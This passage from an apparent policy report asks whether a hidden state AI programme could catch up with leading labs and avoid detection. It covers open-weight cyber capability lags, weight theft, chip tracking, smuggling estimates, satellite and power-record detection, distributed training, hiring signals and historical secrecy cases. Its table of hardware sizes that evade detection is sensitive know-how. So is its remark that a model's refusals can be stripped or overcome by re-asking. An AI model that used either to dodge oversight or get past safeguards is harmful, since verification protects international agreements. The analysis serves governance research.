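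The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag in cyberattack ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. An attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far as the other two.

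AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. But GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the big jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would soon repeat that jump. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks at release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's October figure for the cyber lag was six to seven months.

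The lag may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because general benchmarks don't measure those cyber abilities. Epoch AI's October result also falls at the lower end of his range.

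Publishing weights can't be undone. Users can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the developer can no longer monitor or ban them. AISI met little resistance from recent open models. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when AISI asked again. Outsiders can also test a published model, but testing doesn't show them who is running it or why.

### Stealing weights or methods

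A thief who copies a leading model's weights matches the leader at once, without a training run. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five security levels that researchers at the think tank RAND devised for AI models. The lowest protects against amateur hackers. The highest would have to withstand a state operation that has more than a thousand people and several years, and uses its own hackers, recruited insiders and hardware experts. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A company that serves a billion people has to connect its models to the internet. Nevo also said that most employees don't need direct access to the weights, so a company could apply the strictest rules only to small groups.

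Theft could mislead other states more than any other route to catching up. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Analysts who judged a country by its chips and published models might think it months or years behind when its intelligence service already had a leading model. Even if the thief later promised to delete the model, nobody could confirm the deletion. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips.

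Stolen methods are less useful than stolen weights at first, because the thief still has to train a model. But a tested recipe lets the thief skip most of the experiments. In the worked example, a programme with a complete recipe might finish in close to the 160 days that the final run takes, while a programme that had to discover the methods itself would need years. A stolen recipe is also useful for the next model, whereas stolen weights start to become outdated immediately. Researchers who change employers can legally take some of the same knowledge with them.

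### Why followers mostly stay behind

Efficiency alone doesn't let a follower overtake. If the leader has ten times as much compute and both sides need three times less each year, the leader still has ten times as much. A simple formula gives the delay. Suppose the leader has *k* times the follower's compute, the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, and the follower's hardware stays the same. The follower then matches the leader's present capability after

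log *k* ÷ log *r* years.

With *k* = 10, the delay is 2.1 years if *r* is 3 and one year if *r* is 10. Open-weight models lagged by less than either in 2026, because their developers were also adding chips and could copy the leaders. A hidden programme with a fixed stock of chips and no model to copy would probably face the longer delay. But it could download an open-weight model and start a few months behind, so an isolated programme's slow progress matters mainly for capabilities that no available model has.

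If the leading companies kept their best models for internal use, competitors could not distil or download them. Competitors would still know that the models existed, though, and knowing that something works makes it much easier to work out how. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress during that time.

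Pilz and colleagues identify a performance ceiling as one condition under which followers catch up completely. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so having the best digit reader is now worth very little. Some dangerous tasks may be similar. Once a model can reliably help with an attack, a better model may add little, so a follower that reaches this point may be about as dangerous as the leader for that kind of attack.

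### When arriving late is enough

For biological weapons, the absolute level of capability matters most. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs enough help to succeed, whether or not a company elsewhere has a model two years more advanced. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, in which case even a superior model would not defend well. The leader's head start is then useful only as time to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines or screening orders for dangerous genetic material. A two-year lag allows much more preparation than a six-month lag.

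In cyberattack, the threat from a model depends on both how capable it is and how far it trails the best models. Defenders with a better model can find and repair flaws before attackers with a weaker one discover them, so attackers who get a capability later should find fewer flaws to exploit. For this reason, AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time. But a repair protects users only once they have installed it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading models.

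Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Papadatos's objection is more convincing for nearly everyone except companies with their own security engineers, where Delangue's argument is stronger.

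The lead matters most in direct competition between states. If a country acquires a system for planning military operations two years after its rival, the rival will probably have a better one by then. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage may bring most of the benefit in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Catching up is a much weaker threat in such competition, unless theft closes the gap at a critical moment.

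It is less clear whether automated AI research would help smaller programmes catch up. If it accelerates progress, the first developer to have it may pull further ahead, and a follower who gets it a year later may never catch up. Even a follower who stays behind could be dangerous, because a careless one can lose control of a system that the leader handled safely. Once a follower had automated research, it would also depend less on large training runs. Barnett points out that a model able to do AI research could find better algorithms just by running, and a programme with a modest cluster could use them to train the next model with less compute.

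## Whether the hardware can be hidden

Outsiders can look for secret AI hardware by counting the chips that leave the factories and checking who received them, or by searching for the buildings where chips run. Both methods work better on large programmes, so a catch-up developer with 10,000 H100e is harder to find than a hidden programme meant to rival the leading companies. It therefore matters how small a programme these methods can detect.

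### Counting chips from the factory outward

Few companies can make an advanced AI chip or the equipment and parts it needs. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. If so, a state that wants a big hidden programme has to get its chips from known factories.

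No government tracks chips this way yet, so the best public count starts from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million H100e worldwide. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Chinese customers, counted as a single group, own another 1.12 million, and everyone else owns 3.36 million. The total is higher than the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 because chips take months to deliver and install. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute.

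Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data describes estimating these figures from financial information rather than by tracking individual chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate how that half divides between the customers, and Epoch AI compares the result with what each company reports spending on equipment. The method works well for companies that publish a lot. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed how many it had at the end of 2024 and then reported its electrical capacity every quarter. From this, Epoch AI worked out how many chips CoreWeave was running in 2025 and calculated that they should have earned about $4.93 billion, close to the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For Oracle before 2025, Epoch AI had only one outside estimate.

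A chip can be unattributed without being hidden. Tesla told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100e for training, but Epoch AI's charts put it under "Other" because it is a relatively small owner. Most of the remainder probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Nvidia also earned about 15 per cent of its 2025 data centre revenue from projects backed by governments outside the United States, mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists national laboratories and ordinary businesses that buy their own hardware. Few of these owners have reason to hide, and a researcher with enough time could probably identify most of them.

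Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, about 5 per cent of the total, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments fail to trace only about 1 per cent of sales. Governments that can demand sales records should do better than researchers who read financial reports, but to match the scenario they would have to cut the untraced share to about a fifth. If it stayed at 5 per cent, 10 million of the scenario's 200 million H100e would be untraced.

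The limit is also less strict than it seems, because someone can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though nobody has proved it.

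Chips that China makes itself are even harder to track. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers but doesn't say which ones. If a state diverted chips from its own manufacturer, the diversion wouldn't appear in American companies' sales figures.

### What smuggling shows about the count

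American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and they have produced much of the evidence about where chips go. Because diverting the chips is a crime in the United States, prosecutors investigate it and publish how many chips were involved. One plea deal concerns 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. Selling restricted chips inside China is legal, so dealers there advertise them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 such dealers, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips.

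In April 2026, Epoch AI used both kinds of evidence to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its *diversion* estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduces this figure for allegations that may be exaggerated and for chips that may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. Its *resale* estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers.

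| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Both methods depend on uncertain inputs. The detection rate of 25 per cent comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10 per cent to 60 or 80 per cent (its main text and a footnote give different upper limits). For the dealers, assumed annual sales range from 204 to 12,000 chips. Two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for about 90 per cent of the 282,000 H100e in the diversion evidence. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro group diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth reaching China.

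The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results. That is reasonable if the errors in the two sets are unrelated, but the sets share some cases. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and by ChinaTalk, are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. However, ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's resale method both built on the Center's work, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be among three independent estimates.

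C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in official records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 450 chips. C4ADS also traced the owners of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of hardware, and found possible ties to China.

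Excluding Megaspeed, the records account for about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in documents and covered only six months of government purchases. The records are good evidence that restricted chips reach institutions close to the Chinese state, but they are almost useless for estimating how many.

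Public evidence can show that chips are being diverted, but it arrives late and leaves the amount uncertain by a factor of more than five. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier deals, which improves the record of past smuggling but doesn't recover the chips. Epoch AI's data on diverted chips includes a single order of 2,400, even though that order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

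A hidden state programme might leave less evidence than smugglers do. Reporters found the smuggled chips largely because dealers were looking for customers. A state that takes chips from companies on its own territory doesn't need dealers or have to move the chips across a border.

### Finding the buildings

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs so much cooling equipment that some of it usually sits outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of AI data centres lists the features analysts look for in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A factory might have any one of these, but the combination usually means a data centre.

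The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much hardware is inside. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that their capacity depends closely on the number and size of their fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so

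144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 212 million watts.

This is very close, but other estimates have been less accurate. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, its estimates have ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that value. It also once misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

Images can also show whether a site is running. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, a report on a site with about 88,000 H100e, Epoch AI concluded that one building was operational because its cooling fans had left coloured smears in the picture. Satellites often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. Thermal cameras offer another check. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images from space, released one that shows heat from the cooling systems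 and substations of a large site in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, which shows that heat alone doesn't identify AI.

Construction records supply much of what satellite images don't show. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often includes the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and the building plans. Epoch AI had six sources on power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Many countries publish much less, and a government that wanted to hide a site would publish nothing about it.

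By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute (90 per cent interval: 30 to 79 per cent), up from about 15 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, so the share missing from the map does not show how much hardware can be hidden.

The covered half also doesn't show how well satellites would find a secret site. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from the news, a company announcement or a database, and only then looks for it from above. For example, it found a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after reading which county they were in. It sometimes finds a site by chance, as when it noticed Amazon and Microsoft buildings near a Meta data centre it was studying in Ohio. But its map is mainly evidence that outsiders can measure a site once they know roughly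 where it is. Some standard Amazon data centres can also hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious external cooling fans, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested recognition more directly in 2025 with a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range.

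Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the sample size or the number of ordinary buildings that the program mistook for data centres. If the sample had contained 30 large sites, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true detection rate of only about 90 per cent. Ordinary buildings are also so much more common than data centres that even a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than real finds. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million it examined, while one estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at 335 to 1,325.

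### How size changes the answer

Koopmanschap and Barten compared how visible sites of different sizes would be, assuming that each H100e needs about one kilowatt. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where such equipment looks out of place because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 100,000 H100e needs ten times the power and cooling, which makes it more conspicuous.

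A site with 1,000 H100e uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they photograph the same exteriors and need permission to fly over the country.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. A flat load of 10 megawatts stands out to the utility that supplies it, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has counted 137, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A site drawing 100 kilowatts is one of millions of ordinary customers. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state with a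 secret programme is unlikely to arrange.

Combining different kinds of evidence makes sites harder to hide, because a site that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power. If satellites missed 30 per cent of sites and electricity records independently missed 30 per cent, only 9 per cent would escape both. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions can also help, especially with underground sites. But they have to be close to the target, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

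The comparison so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide anything. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 for sites in plain view comes from a single piece of open research, Clymer's, and that concealment has had too little study. Clymer showed what one program could do with satellite pictures, but an intelligence agency with better images, intercepted messages and human sources may find much smaller sites.

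Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), judge that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. This is compatible with the more hopeful findings about satellites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 5 megawatts, in the range that Clymer's sample didn't cover, and Scher and Thiergart are considering a state that wants to hide it. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the cluster would amount to 12,500 H100e, which Koopmanschap and Barten also think a state might conceal.

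Faster chips also make computing power harder to spot, because satellites and power meters detect heat and electricity, not computation. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* describes a 36-megawatt site with about 43,000 H100e, so 10 megawatts of the same hardware would provide about 12,000. At the ratio of H100e to megawatts in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, 10 megawatts would provide about 16,000. Each new generation of chips therefore lets a site of the same visible size do more work, and the number of H100e that can go undetected slowly rises.

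### Training across several sites

The size of the largest building matters less if a developer can train one model in several places. Within a single cluster, chips exchange updates after every small step over very fast connections. In *distributed training*, each site works on its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes. This greatly reduces the data they exchange, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes part of the work.

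Developers already have an innocent reason to spread training across several sites, because the power available at any one site is limited. One published design links 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and uses 10 gigawatts in total. Satellite images could show all 23, but anyone who assessed them one at a time would underestimate what they could train together.

If training is spread across many small sites, the worry is that none would be large enough to notice. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found in simulations that such training is feasible at about three times the hardware cost of training in one place. Rahman states the penalty as cost and lost efficiency, but for a programme with a fixed stock of chips, it would mostly mean slower training. A run that took 160 days in a single cluster would take about 16 months.

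These results are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest published run that used these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took, and most of the experiments behind the simulation were smaller still. Rahman, who works at MIRI, generally chose pessimistic values for performance at larger scale, but he also assumed that the developer had plenty of training data and was willing to train for up to two years. There is fairly good evidence that distributed training can work at moderate scale, but nobody has publicly shown that it works for a frontier model on many small sites.

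Using many sites also gives outsiders many chances to find one. Suppose a programme has 100 sites and each has a 5 per cent chance of discovery in a year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 stay hidden for the year is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and for very small sites it may be far too high. Finding one site might not expose the rest either, because Rahman notes that inspectors may be unable to prove that a small cluster belongs to a larger effort. But the calculation shows why spreading out doesn't make a programme safe from discovery.

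The threefold cost also makes a distributed programme easier to detect by counting chips, since it needs more of them for the same result. For this reason, Rahman considers chip tracking one of the most effective responses. A registry could record every sale and transfer, and chips could help confirm their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a challenge, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. This gives the chip's general area without revealing the building. The method works only if the key stays secret and the chip has this feature, so chips already in use would need another kind of check.

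### What outsiders can expect to find

The table combines the evidence on buildings and chips. It applies to open methods, and the confidence ratings are this report's own.

| Amount of hardware | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | Looks like any other small building | Effectively undetectable from outside | High |
| 1,000 H100e | Hard to distinguish from a hospital or hotel | Very unlikely to be found by satellite | Fairly high |
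| 10,000 H100e | Mostly detectable by satellite | Could well remain hidden | Low, because one study carries the figure |
| 100,000 H100e at one site | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | High without concealment, low with it |
| 1 million H100e in total | Visible in chip sales and as buildings | Close to the most that public counts leave unexplained | Moderate for 2025, lower as the world's stock grows |

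Outsiders could therefore plausibly detect a hidden programme of the size in the AI 2040 model (500,000 to 1.5 million H100e), but this is far from certain. If the programme occupied a few large sites, there is a good chance that satellite images would reveal them. If it were spread over many small sites, outsiders would depend more on noticing that chips were missing, and today's public accounts of chips are too rough to show with any confidence that half a million are missing.

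Programmes that satellites would probably miss are too small to repeat the largest training runs quickly. Hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100 chips would take about 40 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But the same hardware could have trained Kimi K2.5 in about 168 days, so these programmes are large enough for some kinds of catching up.

As methods improve, each capability needs less compute, so the hardware for it becomes easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to keep lowering its compute threshold to cover the same dangers, and that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

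## Whether people, hiring and publications give a programme away

An AI programme too small for satellites to find still needs people who know how to train models. Outsiders can watch for unusual job advertisements, researchers who change employer, stop publishing or stop appearing at conferences, new limits on travel, and pay far above the usual rate. All of these also happen for innocent reasons, and how much each one reveals depends on how often it happens when nobody is hiding anything.

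### What job advertisements show

Companies have to describe the work they are hiring for, so their job advertisements reveal plans they would otherwise keep quiet. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) read the advertisements for open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. OpenAI had 15 advertisements for work on an unreleased consumer device. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for a portable battery-powered product, another was for someone to run models on the device itself, and a third mentioned a custom chip. These details were enough to infer that the device would be portable, with a camera and probably its own AI chip.

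The same advertisements show companies competing for customers. Over the previous year, sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Research accounted for only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 per cent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research. Total hiring therefore reflects sales much more than research, and a hidden programme doesn't need a sales force.

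Headcounts have the same problem. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, or about 12 new people a day. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis on LessWrong, found slightly faster growth at some frontier companies, with staff numbers at least doubling every year. Epoch AI's *AI companies* compiles staff counts from company statements and press reports, and warns against comparing them too closely. OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside Google DeepMind. The dataset omits Alibaba because too little data exists.

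Chinese companies advertise jobs too. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, studied postings from six of them in June 2026. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up models on Nvidia chips, and for another role it preferred candidates who knew Chinese chips. DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. But the postings didn't show how many chips any company had, or whether it was renting computing power abroad.

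Job advertisements also don't show how many people an organisation hires, since one listing may lead to ten hires or none. An organisation that already has the right people doesn't need to advertise. Google DeepMind's listings reveal almost nothing about sales, for example, because Google's existing sales force does that work. A state could similarly transfer staff from its own laboratories.

Even a very specific job advertisement can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described an Anthropic vacancy for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives". Anthropic later explained in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) that it names the exact harm it wants to prevent so that the right experts apply. That is sensible, but a weapons programme would want people with much the same training.

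Very high pay and sudden departures are also common in this industry. Fortune (2025) reported data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, showing that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and Google DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way. Rivals were responding with very high pay and strict non-compete clauses. A researcher waiting out such a clause may publish nothing for months, which looks to outsiders like recruitment into secret work. But companies that keep hiring each other's staff find it hard to keep secrets from the rest of the industry.

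### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

Unlike job advertisements, research papers name staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found profiles for 211 and past employers or universities for 201. Of those 201, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point.

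Some of these profiles probably belong to other people. The American affiliations include a children's hospital, a cancer centre, several drug companies and a maker of fuel cells, all unlikely workplaces for people who build language models. People with common Chinese names are hard to tell apart in such catalogues. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he is known for having studied and built his career in China. Such mistakes would inflate the number of authors with foreign experience, so the finding that most had none probably holds. They would also inflate the authors' publication records, which weakens the study's claim that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than people thought.

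The Hoover Institution updated its study in June 2026. By then, DeepSeek had published seven main papers with 356 authors in total. Of the 271 whose affiliations were known, 145 had only ever worked or studied in China. A core of 31 people appeared on all seven papers.

The list of names is more useful than the averages for finding a hidden programme. If ten of the core 31 disappeared from the next paper and didn't turn up at another company, that would be worth investigating. But if a researcher has never worked abroad, few foreigners could notice the absence. The absence of new graduates is even harder to notice, because they have no public career to interrupt. Chinese developers rely heavily on new graduates. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese technical jobs required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American companies. Among advertisements that state a figure,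 the gap narrows to 3.4 years against 5.5.

Travel limits are a more direct sign that a state wants to protect what its researchers know. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them as a bargaining chip. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. DeepSeek kept publishing its research despite these restrictions, releasing two more major papers with named authors over the following year or so.

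### What Flyorov noticed

The best-known case of someone inferring secret work from missing papers helped to start the Soviet nuclear programme. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and the leading American physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

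Flyorov was right that American physicists were holding back papers on fission, which they had begun doing in 1940. The silence was a strong clue because fission had been among the most exciting subjects in physics a year or two earlier, and there was no commercial reason for so many people to drop it at once. But Flyorov could not tell from it how large the American effort was or how far it had got. When he wrote his letter, the Americans had not yet built a working reactor.

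Otto Hahn's group in Berlin kept publishing about the products of fission during the Second World War, even though Germany had a secret uranium project. So a laboratory's continued publication is weak evidence that its country isn't hiding a programme.

Besides Flyorov's letter, the Soviet government had British documents about the feasibility of a uranium bomb, which its agents in London had obtained in autumn 1941. Historians disagree about how much difference the letter made, but at most it gave Stalin an independent reason to believe his spies.

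### Spies and defectors

Soviet intelligence later learned far more from people inside the Manhattan Project than it could have learned from published work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, independently passed on similar information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design.

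The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were helping to make. The American public learned of it only when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet Union already knew about it by then.

Biopreparat is a closer precedent for a programme that breaks an agreement. In the early 1970s, just after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union created this network of supposedly civilian laboratories and used it to develop such weapons. According to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, more than 30,000 people worked there at its height.

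In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that was part of the Soviet weapons programme, and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The doubt lasted until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders privately the next year. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that year that the programme had existed.

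| | Suspicion | Knowledge in a rival government | Public proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | Flyorov notices missing papers, early 1942 | Soviet agents obtain documents, from 1941 | The United States announces the bomb, August 1945 |
| **Soviet biological weapons** | Anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Pasechnik defects, October 1989 | Yeltsin acknowledges the programme, 1992 |

*Suspicion* is a reason to look harder. *Knowledge* is information good enough for a government to act on, even if it can't publish the source. *Public proof* is evidence that other countries can check for themselves. The three can come in any order, and in the Soviet biological case ten years passed between suspicion and knowledge. Pasechnik's account convinced British intelligence partly because he had run an institute. An outsider who heard it second-hand would have had less reason to believe it.

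Defectors can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States relied on his claims when it argued for war at the United Nations in February 2003, and he later admitted making them up. A government that already suspects a programme may therefore become wrongly certain of it on one defector's word, unless it can check the account against other evidence.

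### A leak calculation

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for how long a secret is likely to last. If *N* people know it and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the probability of exposure within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year. The formula treats this as a steady rate and adds it up over time. Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million, for the NSA, and the highest about 245 in a million, for the FBI.

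For 1,000 people and the FBI rate, the chance of a leak in one year is 1 − (1 − 0.000245)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.217. Over five years,

*L* = 1 − exp(−5 × 0.217) ≈ 0.66.

DeepSeek's V3 paper listed 148 people under research and engineering, so the first row below is roughly the size of one capable technical team.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest *p* | Same, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
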